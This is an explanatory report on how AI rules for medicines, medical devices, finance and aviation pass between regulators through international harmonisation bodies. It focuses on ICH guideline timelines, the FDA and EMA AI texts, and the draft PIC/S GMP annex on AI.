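# How AI rules for medicine, finance and aviation spread between regulators through international bodies

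## What harmonisation bodies do and how a rule moves between regulators

Most governments leave the detailed rules for medicines, medical devices, aircraft, banks, insurers and securities markets to specialised authorities, known as sector regulators. These regulators now also have to decide how firms in their industries may use artificial intelligence (AI). A regulator's powers end at the border, but many of the firms it supervises sell on several continents. Since the 1940s, regulators have dealt with this mismatch through harmonisation bodies, which are international groups where they agree on common technical texts and then adopt them at home.

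Suppose a company has built AI software that flags possible lung tumours on chest scans, and wants to sell it in the United States, Germany, Japan and Brazil. It must meet each country's rules separately, because no worldwide licence exists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides for the United States. In Germany the company needs a certificate from an independent testing organisation under EU device law, and the EU's general AI law adds further duties. Japan and Brazil have their own approval procedures. A harmonisation body can narrow the differences between these rules, so that the company tests its model once and submits much the same file to each authority. Whether that happens depends less on the body's text than on how the authorities use it.

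### The seven bodies

The International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH) covers medicines. Regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded it in 1990, and industry associations are still members alongside the regulators. In June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to the Swiss medicines regulator's notice *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (Swissmedic, 2026). ICH has issued about 70 guidelines, according to FDA's *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024). They are not law, but ICH expects its regulatory members to implement them.

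Inspectors of medicine factories have their own international body, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), which Jordan joined as the 57th authority on 1 January 2026. Its main text is a guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules that medicine factories must meet and inspectors check. PIC/S keeps this guide aligned with the EU's, and PIC/S and the EU jointly sought comments on a draft annex on AI in PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025). The arrangement between PIC/S members is not legally binding.

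The harmonisation body for medical devices, including diagnostic software, is the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Only regulators make its decisions. IMDRF's (2024) terms of reference list eleven members of its management committee: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Switzerland joined in March 2025, according to the device makers' association MedTech Europe (2025). Counting affiliates and observers, the forum has grown from 17 members to 47 in four years, according to RAPS's *IMDRF emphasizes engagement, governance reform*. It publishes technical documents that members adopt voluntarily.

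The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), one of three harmonisation bodies in finance, brings together the authorities that oversee stock exchanges, brokers and investment funds. Its members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, in some 130 jurisdictions, and a board of 35 of them sets its standards (IOSCO, 2026). The standards have no legal force of their own, but IOSCO promotes them and reviews how members apply them. Its plans for 2026 included a toolkit on AI for supervisors.

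The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes minimum standards for banks, such as how much capital they must hold. According to *International organizations*, by Poland's financial supervisor, KNF, the committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or bank supervisors. Under the committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force, but members commit to putting its standards into domestic rules by dates the committee sets.

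The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) has members from over 200 jurisdictions, which together account for 97% of the world's insurance premiums, according to IAIS's *What we do*. It issues core principles for supervising insurers and strongly encourages members to follow them, but does not prescribe how.

Aviation differs from all of these because its body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), rests on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. ICAO has 193 member states and manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices. A state must conform to a standard or notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. An EU text on Parlementaire Monitor, a Dutch parliamentary site, treats the standards as binding on every contracting state within those limits. With a recommended practice, a state need only try to conform.

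### From one regulator's text to an inspector's visit

A rule often starts with a single regulator reviewing a product that no existing guidance covers. A few like-minded regulators may then write a joint document before a larger body takes up the issue. The US, Canadian and British device regulators did this in 2021, when they published ten principles for machine learning. Within the harmonisation body, a working group of experts writes a draft. ICH alone has roughly 30 such groups at any time, with more than 700 experts.

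The public comment period comes next, and its length hardly varies between bodies. The Basel Committee must consult on its standards and normally allows 90 days. PIC/S and the EU allowed three months for the annex on AI. In March 2026 IMDRF's management committee approved a 90-day consultation on a draft framework for managing AI in medical devices throughout their life cycle, according to IMDRF's *Outcome Statement* (2026). Any large differences in speed between bodies must therefore come from the drafting before the consultation or the bargaining after it.

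Bargaining matters because these bodies mostly decide by consensus. IMDRF does not allow voting, which gives a reluctant member some power to hold up a text, though members may opt out of putting a text into practice in exceptional cases. ICAO standards are harder to block, because once the council adopts a standard, it takes effect unless a majority of states register their disapproval. ICAO estimates that a standard takes about two years from first proposal to adoption.

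Transposition is the step in which a national authority turns an agreed international text into its own guidance or law, and authorities do it differently. The FDA reissues each ICH guideline as FDA guidance in its own format, with only minor editorial changes, because anything more would need fresh approval from every ICH party. FDA staff therefore have to raise objections while the agency's experts are still negotiating, and FDA procedure requires internal sign-off before those experts agree to a draft. Companies also have to raise fundamental problems before the FDA version appears. In the EU, the medicines agency's main scientific committee implements the finished guideline as a European one, according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. Egypt's drug authority took a lighter approach in EDA's *Adoption of The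 International Council for Harmonizations (ICH); Quality Guidelines* (2026), a notice that sets out its position on the guidelines and refers applicants to ICH's own texts for the content.

The last step is inspection or enforcement, where international texts often have less effect. Under the IAIS method for assessing countries, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also use in their reviews of financial systems, a supervisor that has the legislation but does not act on it has generally not met the standard. ICAO had a more basic problem, with reporting. In 2013 its council admitted in ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* that states' reporting of their differences from its standards was "far from satisfactory". Most of the states that failed to report properly had no working procedure for identifying differences.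 ICAO itself took an average of 22 months, in some instances, to publish what states had reported. So even with a treaty and regular audits, it did not have up-to-date information on which states followed its standards.

Some rules skip steps in this process. For example, PIC/S and the EU's inspectors write their GMP texts in a joint group, so a single draft serves as both the regional and the international one.

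### Soft law, reliance and mutual recognition

Nearly everything these bodies publish is soft law, meaning guidance or standards that are not legally binding in themselves but that regulators expect firms to follow. A drug company may in principle depart from an ICH guideline, but it then has to persuade the reviewer that its own method is as good, and few companies want to do that during an application. Soft law also spreads beyond those it formally addresses. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* describes the committee's standards as informal law that even countries outside the committee widely implement.

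Even with a shared text, each authority still does its own checking. Reliance reduces that work by letting one regulator use another's assessment or inspection while still making its own decision. Brazil's device regulator can read a foreign review of the chest-scan software, skip part of the work and still refuse the product. An established example is the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit of a manufacturer serves several regulators. In March 2026 IMDRF held a workshop on its new Reliance Playbook, a guide for regulators that want to work this way. Speakers said that legal limits hinder reliance, while pilots, trust between authorities and shared digital portals help. If a statute requires an authority to assess a device itself, the authority must do so even if it supports reliance at an international forum.

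Mutual recognition goes further. Each side formally agrees to accept the other's inspections or certificates as equivalent to its own, as the EU and the United States do for many inspections of medicine factories. The predecessor of PIC/S, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention of 1970, was a treaty that provided for mutual recognition of inspections. The scheme that began in 1995, and that PIC/S revised in November 2026, is a non-binding arrangement for co-operation. It dropped the treaty's legal commitment in exchange for flexibility, and its membership has kept growing. Members gain confidence in one another's inspectors but remain free to send their own.

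### Why regulators take up one another's rules

*The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) describes four ways one government's policy choice affects another's: learning, competition, coercion and emulation.

Learning means that a government changes its view of what works after watching others. At IMDRF's March 2026 meeting, Uzbekistan, Chile, Malaysia, Mexico, Australia and Brazil presented their attempts at reliance. Competition means that a government adopts a rule to avoid losing trade or investment to a rival. A country whose drug makers export, for example, has reason to seek PIC/S membership once its neighbours have it. Coercion means pressure from a stronger state or an international lender. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, bars foreign airlines from adding routes to the United States if their home authority does not meet ICAO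 standards. Emulation means that a government copies respected peers regardless of local need. A country that adopts Basel standards despite having no large international banks may be an example.

Shipan and Volden (2008) tested a very similar list of four mechanisms in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, using anti-smoking rules in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. They found evidence for all four, though the effect of imitating larger cities soon wore off. They distinguish learning from imitation by whether a government is looking at the policy itself or at who adopted it.

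There are fewer than 675 cases to study among regulators and their AI texts, and dates alone rarely show which mechanism was at work. Between February and July 2026, PIC/S announced applications from Ghana, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and the United Arab Emirates. Either rivalry over exports or a wish to belong to a respected organisation could explain these applications.

"Diffusion" may not be the right word for what happens inside a harmonisation body. In *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, Elkins and Simmons (2005) reserve the term for decisions that influence one another without anybody co-ordinating them, whereas an ICH working group is co-ordinated. On their definition, diffusion happens before the body's work, when other regulators notice a national text, and years later, when countries that had no part in the drafting take up the result.

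### Drafting time and adoption time

Two intervals measure how fast a rule spreads. Drafting time runs from the first national or regional text on a subject to the harmonisation body's final text. Adoption time runs from that final text until national regulators use it.

A small GMP revision from 2026 illustrates both drafting time and adoption time. On 23 June the European Commission published a new version of Annex 19, on the samples that manufacturers must keep. PIC/S adopted the matching text on 22 September, and both versions took effect two days later. The three-month drafting time is about as short as it gets, and this was a narrow change that Europe had already settled. But PIC/S members outside the European Economic Area were only starting the adoption stage. PIC/S invited them to transpose the annex into their own guides, with no deadline.

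Regulators can take a very long time to adopt a guideline. Eglovitch (2024), *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation*, covers a survey that ICH commissioned of regulators from outside its founding group. Implementation of five mid-priority guidelines rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024, though one of the five, on clinical safety data, dates from 1994. The figures are self-reported, but drug companies' impressions broadly matched them. ICH gets some guidelines adopted sooner by requiring regulators to apply them before joining. There are three of these core guidelines, on stability testing, making active ingredients and clinical trials, as the Nigerian outlet SBE News (2025) reported when Nigeria joined.

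For the company with the chest-scan software, a final IMDRF text changes little in Brazil until Brazil's regulator accepts evidence prepared under it. The company is better off with a text that takes five years to write and that members adopt at once than with one that takes two years to write and another ten to adopt. A text that no regulator uses may still have some effect, since firms sometimes follow a draft because they expect it to become the norm, but they can't be sure that an inspector will accept the result.

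Drafting time also trades off against adoption time. Because ICH bans later changes, regulators must settle every disagreement during drafting, which lengthens drafting but ought to shorten adoption. IMDRF's documents are voluntary, so regulators can agree on them more easily, but each has more left to settle at home.

### Sector rules and horizontal law

Sector regulators start from a product whose dangers they know and ask what dangers AI adds. A horizontal AI law regulates the technology across all or most industries, including those, such as recruitment, that have no sector regulator with technical rules for software.

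The main example is the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, and sets lighter disclosure duties for such things as chatbots and synthetic images. It leaves most other AI alone, apart from separate rules for general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must pass an outside check under certain EU safety laws. The chest-scan software meets this second test under the Act as passed in 2024, so its maker must manage risks, control training data, keep records and provide for human oversight, as well as follow the ordinary device rules. The EU has since postponed the date on which the high-risk duties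 begin. Unlike an ICH guideline, the Act applies directly in every member state without first being transposed into national rules, and breaches can lead to fines. It applies directly only to the EU market, so the company owes none of these duties on the copies it sells in Japan.

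## Medicines: ICH's past timelines and its missing AI guideline

Drug companies use AI to predict which patients a medicine may harm, to sort reports of side effects and to inspect vials on the filling line. When the results go into an application, a regulator has to decide how much to trust them. The FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Regulators and companies founded ICH to settle such questions once for many countries. ICH had no AI guideline by early December 2026, and its record on other subjects suggests that one would take three to five years from the start of work.

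### Five steps and a concept paper

Before Step 1, a member proposes a topic, and the ICH Assembly, where all members meet twice a year, chooses among the proposals. A small group then writes a concept paper of a few pages that describes the problem and what a guideline should settle. Once ICH's management committee endorses the paper, experts from regulators and companies form a working group.

At Step 1, the working group develops a technical document until its members agree on it. At Step 2, all ICH members, including the industry associations, confirm that the experts have reached consensus, and then the regulators alone endorse the text as a draft guideline. Step 3 is the public consultation, which each regulator runs under its own "national or regional procedures", in the words of ICH's *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2024). The Swiss regulator, for instance,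 forwards comments to ICH's secretariat and confirms that it has received them, but gives no feedback on individual points, according to Swissmedic's *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*. The working group then reviews the comments from every region and revises the draft.

At Step 4 the regulators adopt the final text, and at Step 5, called transposition, each of them puts it into effect. Even before Step 5, Swissmedic regards a Step 4 text as reflecting the current state of science and technology, according to its *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*.

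### How long Q12, E6(R3) and Q1 took

ICH labels its guidelines by subject: Q for quality, S for safety, E for efficacy (which includes how companies run trials) and M for matters that cut across the others. The table below covers three of these guidelines and M15, a newer one on mathematical models that is relevant to AI.

| Guideline | Subject | Concept paper | Draft for comment (Step 2) | Final text (Step 4) | Concept to final |
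|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q12 | Changes after approval | September 2014 | November 2017 | November 2019 | about 5 years |
| E6(R3), main text | Conduct of clinical trials | November 2019 | May 2023 | January 2025 | about 5 years |
| E6(R3), Annex 2 | Newer trial designs and data sources | November 2019 | November 2024 | June 2026 | about 6½ years |
| Q1 | Stability testing | November 2022 | April 2025 | November 2026 | about 4 years |
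| M15 | Model-informed drug development | late 2022 | November 2024 | January 2026 | about 3 years |

The last column understates drafting time because a national or regional text usually exists some time before ICH takes up the subject. The time from draft to final text varies less than the rest of the process. It was about 15 months for M15, 19 or 20 for Q1 and both parts of E6(R3), and 24 for Q12. Even a working group that started with a finished draft on AI would probably need more than a year to finalize it.

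Q12 had the most difficult path. Drug makers often change their manufacturing processes after approval, for example by switching suppliers, moving to a larger tank or replacing a test. A company that sells in a hundred countries may need separate approval for the same change in most of them, and some regulators take years to answer. Under Q12, the company and the regulator agree on "established conditions", the parts of the manufacturing description that the company can't change without telling the regulator. The company can change the rest under its own quality system. It lists the established conditions in a lifecycle management document and can also agree a protocol for a future change in advance, an idea that device regulators later applied to algorithms.

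The Q12 draft was close to Step 2 when ICH met in Montreal at the end of May 2017. Citeline's *ICH Seeks To Resolve Impasse Over Q12 Legal Review This Week*, published before the next meeting in Geneva, reported that a late legal review by the European Commission had held up the consultation since June, after three years of drafting. ICH released the draft at the Geneva meeting in November, so the review delayed it by about five months.

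The Commission's objection caused more trouble after adoption. An EU regulation determines which changes to a medicine need approval, and no guideline can override it. According to Citeline's *Differences Put Aside As ICH Finalizes Guide On Post Approval Changes*, critics had at first attacked the guideline as incompatible with the law in the EU and some other regions. The regulators adopted it anyway, in Singapore in November 2019, with wording that allowed for regions whose laws did not yet fit. In 2020 the EU adopted Q12 but told companies that established conditions and the lifecycle document did not fit its existing rules. Its amended regulation on changes applied only from January 2025. The FDA, which had no such obstacle, issued its version of Q12 in May 2021. Adoption therefore took 18 months in the United States, while the parts that mattered most to industry took more than five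 years in the EU.

E6(R3) is the third revision of ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, which covers matters such as patients' consent, record-keeping and oversight of trial sites. ICH finished the general principles and an annex on conventional trials first, and these took effect in the EU in July 2025, six months after Step 4. The FDA published its version that September. Annex 2 followed, covering trials that patients join partly from home, trials built into ordinary care, and trials that use real-world data such as health records.

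Annex 2 took 19 months to go from draft to adoption in Rio de Janeiro. Comments had to come in from every region, and the experts had to go through them together. Disagreement does not explain the 19 months, since the final version has no major changes, according to *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026). The working group clarified the definition of digital health technologies, added that patients may consent by video call, and added that the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) must make sure real-world data suit their purpose. EMA has since published a version of E6(R3) that combines Annex 2 with the main text.

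Q1 covers stability testing, in which manufacturers store samples of a medicine at set temperatures and humidity, test them at intervals and work out its shelf life. ICH first agreed on these tests in 1993, and the new Q1 merges a family of guidelines into one. The merger took four years, although the subject is about as settled as any that ICH handles. The Assembly adopted Q1 at its meeting in Prague on 17–18 November 2026, and ICH published it on 26 November with several changes from the draft, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*. By early December, regulators had had little more than a week to start on Step 5.

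The implementation surveys that ICH commissioned, the latest of which gave a rate of 73%, would not have caught the trouble with Q12 because they left out founders such as the EU. Even if they had included the EU, asking whether a regulator has implemented a guideline would probably not show that it has adopted the text but can't use two of the main tools. The 73% is best read as the share of guidelines adopted, which may be higher than the share that companies can fully use.

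### The European reflection paper and the FDA's credibility draft

EMA published the first of the two main regional texts. Its draft reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines appeared on 19 July 2023 and was open for comment until the end of that year, as Citeline's *EMA Opens Discussion On Appropriate Use Of AI In Drug Lifecycle* reported. EMA adopted the final version in September 2024. A reflection paper ranks below a guideline, and EMA uses one to set out its thinking on a subject where it has little experience.

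The paper directs most scrutiny to systems with "high patient risk", which affect the safety of patients, and "high regulatory impact", which weigh heavily in a regulator's decision. EMA does not accept models that keep learning during a pivotal trial, the kind on which approval depends. The company must lock and document the model before opening the test data. For sorting reports of side effects after approval, EMA allows models that keep learning, provided the company monitors their performance.

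The US FDA held an expert workshop in December 2022 and published a discussion paper in May 2023, which drew over 800 comments. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The guidance covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover drug discovery, nor does it cover office uses, such as drafting a submission, that do not affect patients' safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of study results.

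The central idea of the draft is credibility, which the FDA defines as trust in a model's performance for one particular use, built on evidence. A model can therefore be credible for one job and not for another. The company establishes credibility in seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and scope, and whether other evidence will bear on the same question.
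3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing credibility, with a description of the model, its data, its training and how the company will evaluate it.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

Most of the burden depends on step 3, which assesses model risk. This risk combines how much the model's output counts beside other evidence with how much harm a wrong decision would do. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and participants in earlier trials had to stay in hospital for a day after taking it. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk patients, who would go home. The model alone would decide, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In the second, a camera system checks the fill level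 of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could also harm patients, but the manufacturer independently measures a sample from each batch before release, so the FDA rates the model's risk as medium.

A company with a high-risk model has to provide more detail and meet stricter performance criteria. The FDA sets no numerical pass mark and encourages companies to discuss their plans with it early. If the model falls short at step 7, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously, add controls, choose a different modelling approach, or revise or abandon the proposed use.

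### Where M15 comes in

The FDA adapted the first three steps from an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for judging physics-based models of medical devices. M15, the ICH guideline on model-informed drug development, uses much the same vocabulary, including "question of interest", "context of use" and "model risk". It covers mathematical and statistical models that predict a drug's effects, such as a simulation of how quickly children clear a medicine so far tested only in adults. Its purpose is to make drug development more efficient, according to *ICH adopts M15 guideline on model-informed drug development* (Eglovitch, 2026).

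M15 is the closest ICH has come to an AI guideline. The FDA's notice of the final version describes a harmonised framework, with agreed terms, for assessing evidence from models. A reviewer can ask the same opening questions about a neural network as about a pharmacological model. But ICH wrote M15 mainly with pharmacological models in mind, and the structure of those models usually reflects some known biology. M15 is much less helpful with a model whose training data under-represent older patients, or whose accuracy drops when a hospital changes its scanners.

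M15 also moved quickly by ICH standards. EMA's main scientific committee gave final approval on 23 January 2026, according to EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026). ICH formally adopted the guideline six days later, on 29 January, according to its *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). The guideline took effect in the EU in July. Domestic approval can be a formality that runs alongside Step 4 when a regulator's experts have sat in the working group throughout.

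The FDA's 2025 AI draft, by contrast, seems to have stalled. In June 2026 Anindita Saha, an FDA official, told a conference in Philadelphia that the agency was still working through more than 1,400 comments, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*. In July the drug centre added AI to the guidance it planned to issue that year, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. The FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft by early December.

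Staff turnover may be part of the reason. The commissioner, Marty Makary, who had pushed for a centralised approach to AI, left in 2026, and so did the agency's chief AI officer. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes the acting commissioner's assurance that AI remains a top priority. It also quotes Tala Fakhouri, named in the 2025 draft as the drug centre's contact for questions, who found it "unclear now" who was in charge of AI across the agency. A company can follow the draft in the meantime, but each page is marked "Not for Implementation", and the FDA may change any of the seven steps.

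### Ten principles and fifty terms

The two agencies agree on much, but they describe risk in different words, and a company has to satisfy both with the same model. On 14 January 2026 they released a joint list of ten principles after "several months of collaboration" (FDA, 2026). ICH has produced nothing comparable at that speed, though a list of principles is a far smaller task than a guideline.

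EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) gives each principle one or two sentences. Under these principles, developers should follow ethical and human-centric values, define the model's context of use clearly, and keep validation and oversight proportionate to the risk. Teams should combine expertise in the technology with expertise in its use, document the sources and processing of their data, choose data that suit the purpose, and follow applicable legal, technical and cybersecurity standards. Companies should test the whole system, including how people interact with it. They should also monitor it on a schedule and explain its limits to users and patients in plain language.

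The wording shows traces of both regional texts. "Context of use" and "model risk" are the FDA's terms, while "human-centric" is common in EU policy and appears in EMA's reflection paper. This looks like diffusion between two regulators before any harmonisation body has taken part, although officials of the two agencies also co-ordinated the wording directly.

The list leaves out most of what a reviewer would need to turn an application down. It contains no numerical thresholds and no method for working out model risk, even though the second and eighth principles depend on one. The agencies do not say whether a model may keep learning during a trial, which EMA had already answered for pivotal trials, or who is responsible for a model that a company has bought from a supplier. The list does not mention generative AI by name. The law firm McGuireWoods notes in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles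 for AI in Drug Development* that the list is not formal guidance for industry but signals what both regulators may write later. The agencies present it as a foundation and name international harmonisation among the areas for further work.

Their next joint product is a glossary. About 50 terms were under review in June 2026, with publication expected in the last quarter of the year, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting of the EU regulators' data steering group. Definitions determine what a rule covers. If one agency uses "validation" to mean a check on held-out data and the other uses it to mean a factory's formal qualification of equipment, the same sentence in a company's file means different things to each.

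On 16 November 2026, under an executive order, the FDA began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across its public communications. RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward* reports that the change extends to policy documents. On the page that explains the change, FDA (2026), the agency treats the two terms as names for the same technology, and its existing glossary still has "Artificial Intelligence" in the title, so the change need not alter any definition. But the two partners now use different names for the technology, and a third country that borrows from the glossary will have to choose between them.

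### Why ICH has not started

ICH has had chances to take up AI. In May 2025, four months after the FDA's draft, it announced four new topics: real-world evidence, rare diseases, gene and cell therapies, and biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines). That November it decided to begin with real-world evidence and biosimilars (Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH announces new topics, adopts harmonized template for clinical trial protocols*). Its list of work in progress from the June 2026 Assembly in Rio included stability testing, pregnancy, drug impurities and about a dozen other subjects, but nothing specific to AI.

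At a meeting between EU regulators and industry associations on 2 June 2026, an industry speaker asked for early convergence on AI through ICH and its veterinary counterpart, VICH, starting with principles, terminology, risk assessment and validation, according to EMA (2026). Participants there also wanted the EU's future guidance on AI in clinical development to align with M15 and the FDA draft.

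Two weeks later, EMA and the national agencies discussed a possible ICH guideline in their data steering group. According to the minutes, proposals were "emerging", but European guidance remained the first priority. The group expected a mature draft of an annex on computerised systems in clinical trials by late 2026, and consultation on AI in drug safety in the second quarter of 2027. It aimed to finish a guideline on AI in clinical development in 2027. A draft annex on AI in medicine factories, Annex 22, was due for publication in early 2027. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would also require EMA to write AI guidance for the whole life cycle of a medicine, so some of this work may soon be legally required.

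The steering group also worried about having enough experts. An ICH working group would need many of the same people who are drafting the European texts, and they can't do both at full speed.

There is a case for writing regional texts first, because ICH works better when members arrive with experience and a working group can compare two tested guidelines. But by then each agency will have a text to defend, and companies will have built their systems around it. The Q12 dispute was over rules that the EU already had in law and couldn't quickly change. If the EU writes AI requirements into binding texts before ICH begins, its experts will have less room to compromise. The FDA's non-binding guidance would be easier to revise.

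News from the Prague Assembly in November 2026 centred on Q1, though GMP Publishing's *ICH* notes that Q1 was one of several announcements. The Assembly could not have adopted a final AI guideline, because no draft had gone out for consultation. At most it could have accepted AI as a topic, and there is no confirmation that it did. If ICH accepted the topic in mid-2027, a final text would follow in about 2030 at the pace of M15, or 2032 at the pace of E6(R3). ICH is also developing a multi-year roadmap for its guidelines, which will include a revised process for choosing topics, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). The revised process might bring AI forward once it is in place.

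### Learning without drafting: ICMRA and CIOMS

Regulators can learn from each other about AI without waiting for ICH. The International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA) is a forum of agency heads that does not write technical guidelines. In August 2021 it published a report on AI that tested members' existing rules against two hypothetical cases, one of them a system for monitoring drug safety. Its recommendations included a risk-based approach, developed through exchange between the agencies. By June 2026 ICMRA's members were discussing AI in drug safety and sharing operational experience, according to EMA. Little of this reaches companies directly, but officials who have seen how another agency handled a difficult case may write better rules for their own.

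The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a non-governmental body based in Geneva, runs working groups of regulators, companies and academics. In May 2025, one of these groups released a draft report for comment on AI in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects. The draft set out principles such as human oversight, transparency and fairness, and explained how they apply to tasks like screening case reports. CIOMS's *Newsletter # 54* (2026) also covers the subject.

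CIOMS reports have led to ICH guidelines before. In 1992 a CIOMS group proposed a common format for the periodic safety reports that companies send to regulators, and ICH adopted a guideline based on it in 1996. A 2006 CIOMS proposal for safety reports on drugs still in development became an ICH guideline in 2010. Drug safety may therefore be the first area of medicine to get an international AI text. It is also where EMA is most willing to accept models that keep learning, and where the EU has chosen a question-and-answer format so that it can add new cases easily.

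### Whose guidelines?

Critics have long objected to ICH's membership. For its first 25 years, regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan made the decisions, while the guidelines spread far beyond those regions. Patients' groups and generic drug makers had little say. In 2010 the French drug bulletin *Prescrire* called ICH an "exclusive club" of agencies and companies that imposed its rules on the rest of the world. In 2002 the sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed had argued, based on a study of ICH's work on toxicity testing, that members presented cuts in animal testing as scientific progress when the changes also lowered safety standards and saved companies money.

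ICH's founders included companies because companies hold most of the data on how tests perform and must carry out whatever the guideline requires. Only regulators decide at the second half of Step 2 and at Step 4. This protects the formal decisions but does not address Abraham and Reed's complaint, which was about how the experts framed the science in the working groups before any regulator voted.

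ICH's members agreed at a 2013 meeting in Osaka that the organisation needed reform, though some were uneasy about it. In November 2014 Jiho, a Japanese pharmaceutical news service, ran a headline questioning whether a more open ICH could maintain its "tri-polar" leadership. On 23 October 2015 ICH became a legal association with an Assembly and invited regulators from the rest of the world to join those of Europe, Japan, the United States, Canada and Switzerland, according to *ICH announces organisational changes*. Brazil, China and South Korea joined within two years, and Nigeria and South Africa joined in November 2025.

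The World Health Organization (WHO) had used ICH membership as a mark of a "stringent" regulator, whose approvals international buyers of medicines could trust. ICH's expansion led WHO to review that definition, according to the Citeline headline *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'*, and WHO then limited the label to authorities that had belonged before 23 October 2015. The founders have also kept some of their privileges. They have permanent seats on the management committee, while most newer members have to win election to it.

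AI adds some weight to the old complaint. The FDA and EMA, both agencies of ICH's founders, wrote the ten principles and are writing the glossary. If ICH starts from these texts, regulators in Brazil or Nigeria will join a discussion whose vocabulary others have already fixed. The data behind many medical models also come mostly from rich countries. Under the principles, data should be fit for use, but companies are not asked to show that a model works in the population where they want to sell the drug. A Nigerian regulator might well want a guideline to include that requirement.

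A larger membership can slow ICH's work. In 2017 ICH gave itself three years to write a guideline on when results in adults can stand in for trials in children. The industry was cautiously optimistic about that schedule but expected consensus to be difficult as more regulators joined, according to Pink Sheet's *ICH Expansion To Bring New Challenges For Global Consensus On Pediatric Extrapolation*. The regulators adopted the guideline in August 2024, almost seven years after work began. The pandemic caused some of the delay, and it is hard to tell how much of the rest came from the larger membership.

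## Medicine factories: PIC/S and the draft annex on AI

The inspectors who visit medicine factories are further along with AI than ICH is. In July 2025 PIC/S and the EU published a draft annex on AI, Annex 22, to their GMP guides. The six-page draft is specific enough for a company to apply to a single machine on a filling line. It was still a draft in November 2026, and PIC/S and the EU were reconsidering its most disputed rule, which keeps generative AI out of critical work.

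### One draft, two rulebooks

The EU and PIC/S guides both have chapters on general matters, such as documentation, and numbered annexes on specific topics, such as sterile products. Inspectors write new text jointly under a co-operation agreement between PIC/S and EMA. EMA's inspectors' working group represents it, and consists of senior inspectors from the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The two sides hold a single joint consultation, and the European Commission collects the comments.

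The inspectors then send a final text to the Commission, which publishes it in the EU guide. The PIC/S Committee, where the member authorities meet, adopts the matching text for the PIC/S guide. PIC/S then invites members and applicants outside the EEA to transpose it into their own guides.

The narrow 2026 revision of Annex 19 took effect 15 months after EMA's inspectors agreed on it. They adopted the final text in June 2025, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2025), but the Commission published it only a year later. The three months between the EU and PIC/S versions were only part of that time.

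The two versions need not match exactly. Part of Annex 19 covers parallel trade, in which a dealer buys a medicine in one country and resells it in another outside the maker's own distribution. PIC/S kept a note in its version that limits this part to countries whose legislation covers such trade. In 2016 PIC/S left out all of Annex 16, on how a "Qualified Person" certifies each batch for release, because it thought the text too specific to the EU. It added the annex later, according to ECA Academy's *Revision of the PIC/S GMP Guide*.

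A factory that sells medicines to the EU has to meet the EU guide wherever it is, so whether its home authority adopts a new annex may hardly matter to an exporter. National adoption matters more for medicines that a country makes for its own patients. It also matters more for the country's inspectors, who can compare findings with colleagues abroad more easily if they all work from the same text.

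PIC/S also examines the inspectors. Jordan's authority submitted a complete application in January 2021. PIC/S assessed it on paper, then on site in April 2025, and admitted it in January 2026. The Scheme is non-binding, but this assessment gives other members grounds to trust Jordan's inspection reports. The November 2026 revision of the Scheme, the first since 2019, puts more emphasis on members relying on each other's reports. It also creates a separate membership category for organisations, strengthens the role of the PIC/S training academy and changes how the Committee delegates power and oversees the accounts.

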